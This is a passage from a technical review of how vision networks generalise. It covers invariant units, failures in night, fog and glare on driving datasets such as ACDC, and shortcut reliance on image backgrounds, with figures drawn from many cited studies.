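The common default of β = 0.99, at which each batch contributes only 1%, was too high in almost all the experiments. Lowering β often raised accuracy on the missing combinations and made it fluctuate less from one pass to the next, but this was never the most effective of the three changes.

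The third change rewarded invariance directly. If g(x) is the activity of the network's last hidden layer for image x, and x′ is another training image of the same category, the training procedure minimises

classification error + λ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖.

The second term is the distance between the two patterns of activity, and λ sets its weight. For the small objects under different lights, this invariance loss raised accuracy on the missing combinations by about 20% at medium diversity.

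These gains may be hard to reproduce in practice. Sakai and colleagues chose the settings for each method, including the baseline, by their accuracy on the missing combinations in a trial set aside for this purpose. A developer with pictures of the missing combinations could do the same, but could also train on them. The methods also interfered with one another. Using all three gave lower accuracy than ordinary training in 7 of 12 comparisons, while choosing the best single method gave higher accuracy in 11.

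### Do invariant units cause the success?

All four groups found that networks with more invariant units were better at recognising objects in unseen conditions. This could mean that invariant units make such recognition possible, or that varied training produces both independently. Madan and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. Sakai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.891 between their version of the combined score and accuracy on missing combinations, but they calculated it across datasets and levels of diversity, so more diverse training could raise both even if neither affected the other.

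Recognition does not always require invariant units. Zaidi and colleagues compared a unit's activity a for an ordinary image with its activity b for the changed image, using the score

1 − |a − b|/(a + b).

Networks could be accurate on categories they had seen with the change in training, even when their units had low invariance scores. Cooper and colleagues likewise found that when networks had seen objects from all angles in training, they recognised them almost perfectly, however invariant their units were.

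A network can recognise an object across views even when its individual units are not invariant. Suppose one unit has activities of 1, 0.5 and 0 for a van seen from the front, at an angle and from the side, and another has 0, 0.5 and 1. Both have an invariance score of 0, but their sum is 1 in every view, so a later layer that adds them can recognise the van from any of the three. Bakry and colleagues distinguished between a network that maps all views of an object to nearly the same features and one that keeps the views distinct but separates them from the views of other objects.

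The example also suggests why the second arrangement may fail for missing combinations. If training never includes the van's side view, the later layer isn't trained to count the second unit as evidence for a van. A unit that already responds to the van from both sides avoids this problem. Cooper and colleagues propose that such units develop from objects seen from all angles and also respond to features that other objects share, such as a similar wing or wheel. In support of this, they found that a network's invariance scores for fully seen and partly seen objects were mostly within about 0.1 of each other.

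Sakai and colleagues come closest to testing cause and effect, because the invariance loss acts directly on invariance. They compared each method with ordinary training in 12 pairings of dataset and diversity, and recorded whether the combined score and accuracy on the missing combinations rose.

| Method | Accuracy rose | Score rose | Accuracy rose when score rose | Accuracy rose when score did not |
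|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer training | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Adjusted batch normalisation | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Invariance loss | 11 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 2 |
| Total | 29 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 23 of 26 | 6 of 10 |

The invariance loss raised accuracy in all ten cases in which it raised the score. This fits the causal explanation, but the loss changes weights throughout the network and could improve accuracy in other ways. The overall difference between 23 of 26 and 6 of 10 could also be due to chance. If the two outcomes were unrelated and all 36 cases independent, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur about 8% of the time. The cases were not fully independent either, because all three methods used the same datasets.

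A more direct test is to disable units and see what the network can no longer do. Zaidi and colleagues disabled the weakly active units for each image, 80% to 90% of the total, and accuracy fell by less than 1% overall. When they disabled the strongly active units, accuracy became very low. The strongly active units therefore carry the information, but they include both invariant and non-invariant units. To isolate the effect of invariance, an experimenter would have to disable only the invariant units, then only equally active non-invariant units, and compare the results.

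Invariant units are therefore a plausible cause of generalisation, but probably not the only one, since accuracy also rose in 6 of the 10 cases without a higher score. In 3 of 26 cases, accuracy did not rise despite a higher score. These scores can help a developer investigate why a network fails, but they cannot replace a test on the missing combinations.

### From small grids to deployed networks

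The networks in these experiments were small by current standards. Madan and colleagues trained theirs from scratch on a few thousand car images, and Cooper and colleagues' objects were always centred, fully visible and evenly lit. Little can therefore be inferred from the size of the drops about a deployed detector, which learns from far more varied images and often starts from a pretrained model. The benefit of diversity is better supported, because it appeared in rendered scenes, in photographs and with several network designs. Uselis and colleagues' results with foundation models suggest that pretraining reduces the problem but does not remove it.

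Real driving also varies in many more ways than a two-way grid can show. Suppose a team distinguishes 20 kinds of object, 12 viewing angles, 5 kinds of light and 4 distances. The team might have pictures for all 240 combinations of object and angle, but could still lack them for most of the 4,800 combinations that include light and distance. Collecting pictures for every combination would be expensive, so the team needs to know which ones a network can recognise after training on the others. Cooper and colleagues' results suggest giving priority to pictures of objects turned about a vertical axis, because rotating existing pictures cannot produce those views.

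Pedestrians are a further difficulty. Madan and colleagues studied only rigid objects and note that the parts of a person or animal can take many arrangements in the same view. Posture therefore adds another factor to the grid, and a single rotation can't describe it as it can a car's angle. None of the four grid and transfer studies measured how well a network recognises crouching people from behind after seeing people crouch from the front.

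## What do darkness, glare and weather do to recognition?

The grid experiments used only a few fixed light settings, such as the coloured spotlights that Sakai and colleagues shone on small objects. Outdoor light varies far more, and at the extremes the camera no longer records parts of the scene. A network can therefore fail at night because the image lacks the information it needs. It can also fail because its features do not use information that the image contains, and more training can correct only this second fault.

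### How light becomes pixel values

Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*, start from a standard model of reflection. At a point x and wavelength λ, the light travelling from a surface to the camera is

E(λ, x) = e(λ, x) × [(1 − ρ(x))² R(λ, x) + ρ(x)].

Here e is the illumination, R is the reflectance of the material and ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects directly, like a mirror. The mirror part, e × ρ, does not contain R, so a highlight on a wet road shows the colour of the lamp but not of the asphalt. For a perfectly matte surface, ρ is zero and only e × R remains. A camera then adds random noise n and cuts off everything above its maximum, which is 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image:

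pixel = min(255, e × R + n).

Suppose two neighbouring surfaces have reflectances of 0.2 and 0.6, and a network divides each pixel by the average of the pair.

| Situation | Recorded values | After division |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight of 100 | 20, 60 | 0.50, 1.50 |
| Both dimmed to 10 | 2, 6 | 0.50, 1.50 |
| Shadow of 25 on the paler surface only | 20, 15 | 1.14, 0.86 |
| Glare of 2,000 | 255, 255 | 1.00, 1.00 |
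| Dimmed to 10, with noise of +1 and −1 | 3, 5 | 0.75, 1.25 |

Division cancels uniform dimming exactly, but not the shadow, which makes the paler surface look like the darker one. The saturated pixels are equal, so the edge between the surfaces has disappeared. Noise halves the contrast in dim light, but noise of the same size would hardly matter in daylight, where the divided values would be 0.53 and 1.48. Fog scatters extra light towards the camera. If only a tenth of the light from the surfaces gets through and the fog adds 90, the values 20 and 60 become 92 and 96, and division leaves almost no contrast.

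The dimmed image still contains the information, but a network trained in daylight may fail on it because its later layers were fitted to larger values. When Lengyel and colleagues darkened the light on rendered objects, average activity shifted in every layer they examined in an ordinary ResNet-18. In the saturated image, no calculation on those two pixels can tell the surfaces apart, so the network can only estimate the difference from the surroundings or from earlier frames. Noise is an intermediate case because averaging over many pixels reduces it but also blurs small objects.

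### Driving in four bad conditions

*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) measures these effects on real roads, using 4,006 images from drives in Switzerland, about 1,000 each in fog, at night, in rain and in snow. Each recording contains only one of these conditions, in an intense form. The team also drove every route in clear daylight and used satellite positioning to match each image with a clear view of roughly the same scene. An earlier collection, Dark Zurich, has a similar design but only 201 labelled images, all taken at night.

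The task is semantic segmentation, which assigns a class such as "road" or "person" to every pixel. The score measures overlap with the true areas, as in Lilova and colleagues' test, but here it is averaged over 19 classes and is out of 100.

HRNet, a CNN that was among the best at the time, scored 80.4 on Cityscapes, a standard dataset of city street images taken in clear daylight. Its scores on ACDC depended heavily on the training images.

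| Training images | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All of ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 | 35.3 |
| ACDC | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

RefineNet, an older network, scored 43.7 on ACDC after training on Cityscapes, well above HRNet. After training on ACDC it scored only 65.3, so HRNet was the better network only when it had trained on the bad conditions. Training HRNet on both datasets gave 81.2 on Cityscapes and 74.8 on ACDC, so learning the bad conditions did not reduce its accuracy in clear weather.

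Averaging over all classes can also make the wrong condition look the most dangerous. Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate copy of DeepLabv3+, another CNN, for each condition.

| Condition | All classes | Person | Traffic sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 68.7 | 53.5 | 71.7 |
| Night | 59.2 | 67.4 | 54.4 |
| Rain | 73.5 | 70.8 | 75.9 |
| Snow | 70.5 | 78.2 | 74.5 |

The average segmentation score was lowest at night, but people were hardest to segment in fog. Sakaridis and colleagues suggest that fog lowers the contrast of distant people, who already cover few pixels. Road and pavement had their lowest scores in snow, which makes them look alike.

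These conditions can also occur together. *BTSeg* (2023) describes ACG, a later test collection of 922 images that include mixtures such as rain at night. Separate scores for rain and night do not show how well a network will do with both at once, as with the combined turning and resizing of objects in Abbas and Deny's tests.

### Lost by the camera or missed by the network

The HRNet scores help separate the two kinds of failure. Training on ACDC raised HRNet's score at night from 20.6 to 65.3. Training cannot add information to a test image, so the night images must have contained information that the daylight features failed to use.

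Only part of that gain came from learning about darkness. DeepLabv3+ scored 25.0 at night after training on Cityscapes and 59.2 after training on ACDC's night images. A copy trained only on ACDC's fog images, all taken by day, scored 40.7 at night. Training without night images therefore produced nearly half the gain, perhaps because the network had become familiar with the camera and the Swiss roads, or with low contrast in general.

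The labels in ACDC roughly indicate what the camera failed to capture. Annotators first marked only what they could identify with certainty in the bad image, then added or corrected labels after consulting the clear view and the original video. Pixels whose labels changed in the second round count as "invalid", meaning that even a person could not identify them reliably from the image alone.

Sakaridis and colleagues then used a score that gives credit for flagging an invalid pixel instead of classifying it. When they supplied the annotators' flags, DeepLabv3+ gained 7.9 points at night and 4.4 in fog, but only 1.5 in rain and in snow. Unreadable regions therefore account for more of the errors at night than in rain. The measure depends on the camera, a consumer model recording 8-bit video, and a more sensitive sensor might have made some of those regions readable. It is also limited by what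 people can see, and a network might detect patterns too faint for a person to notice.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer networks lose less accuracy when conditions change from clear to bad. A model in *FRIEREN* (2025) scored 81.9 on Cityscapes and 61.9 on ACDC without training on bad weather, a drop of 20 points, compared with 45 for HRNet. A survey, *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), credits foundation models with much of the recent progress on unfamiliar road scenes.

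*Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) describes a design that combines features from CLIP and DINOv2. It leaves both foundation models unchanged and trains the remaining layers on Cityscapes alone. It scored 83.7 in fog, 75.3 in snow, 74.2 in rain and 57.9 at night. In the same comparison, a CNN method from 2021 scored 64.3 in fog and 24.3 at night. Two methods based on foundation models had already reached 55.9 and 57.4 at night by 2024, so most of the improvement at night came before this design. The foundation models' pretraining data probably included night and fog pictures, so these conditions were not necessarily new to them.

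Other methods also train on bad-weather images, but without labels for them. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a second network to select which classes the segmentation network trains on at each stage. This raised the score of the segmentation method it builds on from 68.0 to 72.9 on ACDC, and from 42.1 to 52.8 on Dark Zurich's validation images. The closest competing methods scored 72.6 and 72.7 on ACDC, so the improvement over them is very small.

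*LiDSeg* (2026) reports a score of 75.1 for a lightweight network trained with labelled images. HRNet, which needs much more computation, scored about the same in 2021. The lightweight network still performed worst at night.

### Increasing the severity step by step

Fog can be thin or dense, and a score for "fog" does not show how dense it must be before a network fails. To find out, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, generated pictures with gradually increasing changes. They used a diffusion model, which creates images from text descriptions, and trained a small set of extra weights for each object class and each change. If θ stands for the model's original weights and Δ for the extra ones, the picture comes from a model with weights

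θ + s × Δ.

Raising s from zero adds snow, for example, while roughly preserving the object's shape. The benchmark has 14 such changes: snow, rain, fog, smog, dust, sandstorms and eight artistic styles. It contains about 32,000 pictures at each of six values of s, including zero. Strong changes sometimes destroyed the object, so an automatic filter removed pictures that no longer seemed to show it. In a check by human viewers, about 1% of the remaining pictures did not show the right class.

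Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on real photographs of ten kinds of object and tested it on generated weather. Accuracy stayed at about 95% as the strength of the change, s, rose to 1.5, and began to fall at s = 2, most steeply in fog. A classifier's failure point for a picture is the smallest s at which it gives a wrong answer. In tests of other classifiers, failure points under snow were spread over a range of s, whereas many of those in the cartoon style were clustered around s = 1.5. For some changes, the ranking of the classifiers depended on s. For example, a vision transformer was the best of its group on pictures lightly altered towards a painting style but fell behind on strongly altered ones.

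A developer could use such curves to choose a classifier that degrades slowly, but s has no physical unit, such as metres of visibility, so the curves cannot set the limits of an operational design domain. The same ResNet-50 did worse on real bad-weather photographs than on the generated ones. Dünkel and colleagues attribute this to other differences in the photographs, such as image quality, but the generated weather may also have been milder. None of the 14 changes represents darkness or glare.

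### Features that move and answers that mostly stay

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured how far the features of four versions of CLIP and two of DINOv2 moved under nine changes to the image, including brightness, noise, blur, and artificial fog and frost. Each model converts an image into a feature vector of length 1, and the score is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the vectors of all versions of the image. A radius of 0 means that the features did not change, and a radius of 1 means that they spread out evenly in all directions.

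Liu and colleagues conclude that the models are "generally non-robust", but the changes often had little effect on classification. On unchanged ImageNet images, CLIP was right 68.4% of the time and DINOv2, with an added classifier, 86.6%. The following figures are the percentage points of accuracy lost, averaged over several strengths of each change.

| Change | CLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 2.1 | 0.9 |
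| Fog | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| Noise | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Blur as if through glass | 9.4 | 3.7 |

On photographs of food, frost lowered CLIP's accuracy by 12.7 points and DINOv2's by 9.1. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the radius, which reflects how far the features move, so the radius is useful for predicting which changes will reduce accuracy. However, features can move without crossing the boundary between two classes, so a nonzero radius is not necessarily a problem.

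The small losses for brightness and fog are also weak evidence of how well recognition works on real roads. Adjusting the brightness of a daylight photograph is close to the uniform dimming in the first table, which was the easiest case, and is no substitute for a photograph taken at night.

### Training on the missing conditions

The most direct remedy for features that fail in certain conditions is to train on those conditions. Sakaridis and colleagues' comparisons suggest that real images help more than simple artificial ones. In fog, RefineNet trained on clear images scored 46.4, a method trained on Cityscapes images with added artificial fog scored 45.6, and a method that used both artificial fog and real foggy images scored 51.2. At night, RefineNet scored 29.0, and a method that also used images from Dark Zurich scored 42.9. These methods differed in more than their data, so the gains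 only roughly indicate how much the images helped. *LiDSeg* also uses artificial weather for pretraining but then trains on labelled ACDC images, and its final score does not show how much each step contributed.

Each ACDC image took 3.3 hours to annotate on average. DeepLabv2, an older CNN, scored 38.0 on ACDC after training on Cityscapes, 47.1 with 100 labelled ACDC images (about 330 hours of annotation) and 55.3 with all 1,600 training images (about 5,300 hours). In 2021, the best of eight methods that used the whole training set without labels scored 45.7, slightly below the result with 100 labelled images. Wang and colleagues have since reached 58.7 with DeepLabv2, using labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled ACDC images. A team that can record bad weather may therefore no longer need to label most of the recordings for training, though it still needs labels for testing.

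### Changing the input or adapting in use

A team with no night images can build the division by brightness into the network. Lengyel and colleagues did this with a first layer that replaces the image with a map of edges. The strength of an edge depends on the difference between neighbouring values divided by their brightness. For the two surfaces in the first table, this gives (60 − 20)/40 = 1 in daylight and (6 − 2)/4 = 1 after dimming. The layer also learns how widely to smooth the image, because more smoothing reduces noise but loses detail.

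A ResNet-18 trained on daylight photographs of ten kinds of object correctly classified 80.4% of new daylight photographs but only 48.3% of night photographs. A version with an extra layer scored 81.5% and 59.7%, recovering about a third of the accuracy lost between day and night. Rescaling the whole image to a standard brightness did not help. Other versions of the layer also cancelled shadow edges, under stricter assumptions about the light, but they were less accurate at night because they missed edges between greyish surfaces and amplified noise.

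Another option is to adapt the network during use. Batch normalisation ordinarily relies on averages from training, but AdaBN recomputes them from the current batch of test images. Lengyel and colleagues compared both remedies on night-time street scenes, using RefineNet trained on Cityscapes. The table also includes MGCDA, which trains on night images as well.

| Method | Trained on night images | Nighttime Driving | Dark Zurich |
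|---|---|---|---|
| RefineNet | no | 34.1 | 30.6 |
| AdaBN | no | 36.3 | 31.3 |
| Edge layer | no | 41.6 | 34.5 |
| MGCDA | yes | 49.4 | 42.5 |

The edge layer helped more than adapting the model during use, and training on night images helped most. The two test sets contain only 50 and 151 images. AdaBN works best with large batches in which all classes are equally common, which successive frames from one street are unlikely to provide.

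The edge layer makes the network less selective because it discards colour. A network given only edges would have to identify a red traffic light from its position in the housing. Lengyel and colleagues tried including the original colours alongside the edges, but this made the results worse.

### Adding another sensor

None of these methods can restore a saturated or completely black region of an image, so the vehicle needs another kind of sensor. Lidar and radar don't depend on daylight because they send out their own laser pulses and radio waves, and a thermal camera records the heat that people and engines give off. This limitation matters most for systems that rely on cameras alone, such as the Tesla software that US regulators have investigated after crashes in poor visibility.

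*MUSES* (2024) provides 2,500 driving scenes for studying such combinations. Each has matched recordings from an ordinary camera, a lidar, a radar and an event camera, which registers changes in brightness instead of whole frames. Its experiments indicate that the additional sensors improve segmentation of the scene. Bad weather still limits perception, because fog also scatters the lidar's laser light, and radar gives a much coarser picture than a camera. A network that combines the sensors also has to learn when to rely on each one, so its training set needs scenes in which the camera misses a pedestrian that another sensor detects.

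## How much does recognition depend on the background?

Even in clear daylight, a network can make errors by relying on an object's surroundings, as the pedestrian detector could with zebra crossings. A weaker correlation between an object and its background can have nearly the same effect.

### Why training favours the background

Training reduces errors on the training images, and any cue that predicts the label helps reduce them. Suppose the team adds pictures until people and crossings go together in 950 of 1,000 images.

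| | Crossing | No crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 475 | 25 |
| No person | 25 | 475 |

A classifier that labels an image "person" whenever it detects stripes is right on 950 of these images, and it will also score about 95% on held-out images from the same collection. If the background matches the label in only 5% of the images it meets in use, its accuracy falls to 5%. If crossings and people are unrelated, it is right half the time. It misses every person who is away from a crossing, whatever its overall accuracy.

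Now suppose a second classifier ignores the background and is right on 90% of images in each of the four groups. It would be far safer on the street, but it makes twice as many training errors as the first. Combining the two cues is no more accurate than using the stripes alone, if their errors are independent. The odds that the stripes give the right answer are 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, and the odds for the object are 9 to 1, so when the two disagree, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of the stripes. The most accurate rule for this data is therefore to follow the stripes every time.

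A clear view of a nearby person can be strong enough evidence to outweigh odds of 19 to 1, but a view of a distant or blurred figure may not be. Researchers call a cue like the stripes a shortcut, and they call it shortcut learning when a network comes to depend on one.

A network's structure also mixes object and background. If an object covers 2 of the 49 positions in a 7-by-7 feature map, the other 47 values in the global average come from its surroundings. Detectors usually pool over a rectangle, which includes background in the corners, and each value in the map also depends on pixels outside the rectangle. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) showed both effects with a partly hidden cat that the detector YOLOv3 had labelled a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's box did not change the label. When they also blanked the background inside the box,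 the label became "cat", and when they put random noise outside the box, it became "dog".

Vision transformers can mix information from the object and the background through self-attention. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) reports that training with one label per image tends to make these networks spread information about the object into background patches. Restricting attention to nearby patches made the features more centred on the object but lowered accuracy.

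Training on captions can also lead models to learn shortcuts. A caption such as "a photo of a landbird" doesn't mention the land behind the bird. *SAGE* (2025) argues that if most pictures with such captions show land, CLIP may associate the words with the background as well as with the bird.

### Moving the camera and swapping the background

The best-known experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and used the networks of that time. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras triggered by the movement or heat of a passing animal. They trained Inception-v3 on 13,553 pictures from ten locations in the American Southwest to identify 15 kinds of animal. They tested it on pictures taken on other days at the same locations and on pictures from nine new locations in the same region.

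| Input | Error at known locations | Error at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Picture cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

Cropping removed most of the scenery and halved the errors, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations as at familiar ones, so scenery outside the crop cannot be the only cause. The crops still contained some background, and the locations also differed in lighting and camera type. The mix of species was similar at both sets of locations, so it probably does not explain the difference.

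Adding more training images from the same locations barely improved accuracy on cropped animals at new locations, which was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4% with a quarter, half and all of the images. Detecting animals transferred better than classifying them, with average precision falling only from about 77 to 71. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) therefore proposes a general animal detector followed by a classifier trained on a small number of local labels.

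A camera trap is an extreme case because it records nearly the same background for months. A car passes thousands of backgrounds in a day, so the doubling of errors can't be taken as an estimate for road use. Fixed cameras at a junction or in a warehouse are more like camera traps.

In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues grouped ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Networks trained only on pictures with the object removed correctly classified 40% to 50% of ordinary pictures, compared with 11% for guessing.

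One test compared normally trained networks' accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class with their accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from random classes. Both sets of images contain the same errors from cutting out the objects, so the difference in accuracy measures the influence of the background. With random backgrounds, networks trained on all of ImageNet lost 6 to 14 percentage points, and networks trained only on the nine classes lost 13 to 22. It is unclear why the second group lost more, since neither the number of classes nor the number of images seemed to explain it.

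An average over random backgrounds understates the effect of the worst ones. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network name the background's class instead. A single insect background did this to 52% of the objects that were not insects. For about 35% of images, the networks named the original picture correctly but failed when the same object had a random background, so Xiao and colleagues estimate that the networks needed the background for those images. This estimate is probably somewhat high, since pasting alone causes some errors.

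Training on images with random backgrounds raised accuracy on such images by 17.3 points but lowered it on the original images. The network had stopped using the background as a cue, which was misleading when backgrounds were random but helpful in the original images.

### An elephant in the living room

Other objects are part of the background too. In 2018, Rosenfeld and colleagues pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. A strong detector of the time missed the elephant in many positions and labeled it a chair in one. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room, and relabeled a chair as a couch.

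They repeated the test with 29 images, moving a pasted object in steps of five pixels. They matched the detector's original boxes with its new ones and counted a position as affected if the average overlap fell below 0.5. Missing boxes lowered the average. The pasted object disturbed other detections in 20.6% of positions. Much of this happened because it covered other objects, but the share was still 4.5% when it touched none of the original boxes.

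An unfamiliar combination of objects is only one possible cause of these errors. Similar errors occurred when the experimenters copied an object to another place in its own picture, and a cow's foot near a television was labelled a remote control. The sharp edges of pasted objects may also confuse a detector. Detectors also discard boxes that overlap one with a higher confidence score, so losing one box can bring back another, and the change can spread across the image.

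### Training for the worst group

If a team knows which background is misleading, it can divide its images into groups, like the four cells of the crossing table, and measure the accuracy in each. The lowest of these accuracies is called worst-group accuracy, and it would be zero for the classifier that relies on stripes.

For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a test called Waterbirds by pasting birds onto pictures of water or land. Most waterbirds were on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. The researchers compared ordinary training, which minimises the average error, with a method called group DRO, which minimises

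max over groups g of (average error in group g).

They used a ResNet-50 and measured accuracy on new images.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Ordinary, strong weight penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group DRO, strong weight penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 93.8% | 6.7% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 93.2% | 86.0% |

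Group DRO, which minimizes the largest group error, is unreliable alone because a large network can fit every training image, including the 56 rare ones. The largest training error is then close to zero, so there is almost nothing left to reduce. On a set of celebrity faces, Group DRO left worst-group accuracy unchanged at 41.1%. The choice of objective matters when a strong penalty on large weights, or early stopping, keeps the network from fitting every image. Under the same restrictions, ordinary training fit the common groups at the expense of the rare one.

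Stopping early is thus counterproductive in ordinary training here, as it was for the missing combinations in Sakai and colleagues' experiments. The larger difficulty is that group DRO needs a group label for every training image, so the team has to identify the shortcut in advance. The makeup of a group can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most existing methods lost worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species within the rare group changed.

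### Foundation models since 2025

Newer models still depend on the background. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, tested 35 models, including CNNs, vision transformers and CLIP, on ImageNet objects pasted onto 1,137 backgrounds from which they had removed the original object. They measured how unrelated an object was to the background's original class by comparing a classifier's weights u and v for the two classes:

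distance = 1 − (u · v)/(‖u‖‖v‖).

This distance is an average over ten classifiers. Accuracy was 9 to 19 percentage points lower on the least related backgrounds than on the most closely related ones, and it declined in all 35 models. Classifiers trained on DINOv2 features showed the same pattern. Putting the object on a plain or noisy background lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points compared with the original photograph. When shown only the background, six of the models still picked the missing object from 1,000 classes correctly 13.3% of the time on average.

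On some backgrounds, more often human environments than natural ones, recognition improved rather than declined as the object became less related to the background. Measuring distance with a dictionary of word meanings or CLIP's text features also gave different curves. The steady decline therefore applies to similarity as measured by classifiers, which may not match people's sense of which backgrounds fit an object. Pasting can also create mismatched lighting or perspective, whose effect is hard to separate from that of an unsuitable scene.

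A vision transformer sometimes misclassified an image even though many patches had identified the object. In 98.7% of these cases, the correct class was among the model's top five predictions. Reranking the classes by where the evidence lay in the image corrected 4,277 such errors but made 456 correct answers wrong. However, Bersch and colleagues chose the reranking rule using the same images, and most of the additional errors on unrelated backgrounds occurred when few patches had detected the object.

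Using a larger model does not reliably reduce dependence on the background. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 vision-language models on UrbanCars, a set of pictures with cars pasted into town or country scenes beside a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The models had to tell town cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as pickups. Model size had a rank correlation of 0.68 with accuracy on ImageNet but only 0.05 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. The amount of training data had a rank correlation of 0.41 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars.

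Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4%. Models trained on a filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7%, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this difference to filtering alone, but the averages cover different model designs. A low score in one group does not prove that the background caused the errors, because a model can also score badly there if it tends to label every car a sedan.

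Some other tests separate these causes less well. CounterAnimal divides animal photographs into an "easy" set and a "hard" set, meant to show common and unusual backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) argues that the sets were divided by CLIP's accuracy, so the hard pictures may be difficult for other reasons. ObjectNet has a similar problem because it varied other things along with the background.

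*ORIC* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images. Four models scored 96% to 100% on 50 questions about whether an object was present in a scene that suited it. Accuracy dropped substantially when the experimenters asked about objects that did not fit the scene, using the same pictures. The new objects may also have been smaller or harder to see, so context may not explain the whole drop.

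### Unexpected objects on the road

These experiments mostly used animals, household objects and pasted cars. Research on road scenes has concentrated on the related problem of objects that belong to none of the detector's classes. According to *Detecting What Matters* (2025), a detector can miss such an object, for example a dead animal in the road, or confidently assign it to a familiar class. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) describes how segmentation networks likewise give spurious labels to areas containing unfamiliar objects.

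A fridge on a motorway is an unfamiliar kind of object in an unfamiliar place, so failures of this kind don't show how much the place contributed. To measure that, an experimenter would have to show a road detector the same pedestrian at a crossing, on a motorway and in front of a hedge, keeping size and lighting the same. Results from general images make some loss of accuracy likely, but they don't show how large it would be.

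Some recognition errors on the road come from using too little context. A picture of a stop sign on a billboard has the right shape and colour, and only its surroundings show that drivers need not obey it. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports a failure in which GPT-4o, asked to flag unusual scenes, recognised such a billboard but classified the scene as normal, although a car's detector might have mistaken the picture for a real sign.

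Context can also help a system decide which unfamiliar objects matter. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, 2025) uses the scene's layout to filter out anomalies irrelevant to driving.

### What context contributes

People rely on context too, particularly when an object is small. Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019), in *Putting visual object recognition in context*, showed people photographs for 200 milliseconds and asked them to name the object in a marked box. Without the surroundings, people correctly named the smallest objects, 16 to 32 pixels across, 14% of the time. With the full picture, they were correct about two thirds of the time, 4.7 times as often. For the largest objects, the full picture raised accuracy from 67% by a factor of only 1.1.

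Moderately blurring the surroundings made no detectable difference, and only a strong blur removed their benefit. A distant pedestrian on a road camera may cover no more pixels than the smallest objects in this experiment, so a detector that did not use the surroundings would lose useful evidence when the object itself provides the least.

Context also helps detect partly hidden objects. King, Leeds and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*, identified the type of scene and then either selected a detector trained for it or adjusted the detector's scores. Both methods improved detection overall. Context also includes the behavior of other road users. If all the cars ahead slow down and steer around the same spot, something is probably there. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications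 with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, used explicit rules of this kind to find obstacles the perception model had missed.

Suppressing the background therefore discards useful information, as it did when Xiao and colleagues trained on random backgrounds. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) propose using both the object and its background. One classifier is applied to the cropped object and another to the whole picture. The system weights each crop by how likely it is to contain a complete object, then takes the answer with the higher confidence.

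In one example, CLIP classified a cropped car as a plug with 46% confidence but recognised it in the full picture with 80% confidence. In another, it recognised a cropped apple with 99% confidence but classified it as a tennis ball in the full picture with 89% confidence. Choosing the more confident answer was right both times. Across the tests, this rule usually performed nearly as well as the better of the crop and full-picture classifiers. But it fails if a misleading background makes the network more confident than the object does.

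### When context becomes a hazard

A detector can use context correctly and still be dangerous. Suppose a blurred shape is 200 times as likely to appear when a person is present as when nobody is. The detector multiplies 200 by the odds of finding a person in that kind of place.

| Place | Odds before looking at the shape | Odds afterwards | Probability of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| City street | 1 to 10 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
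| Motorway | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 5 | 17% |

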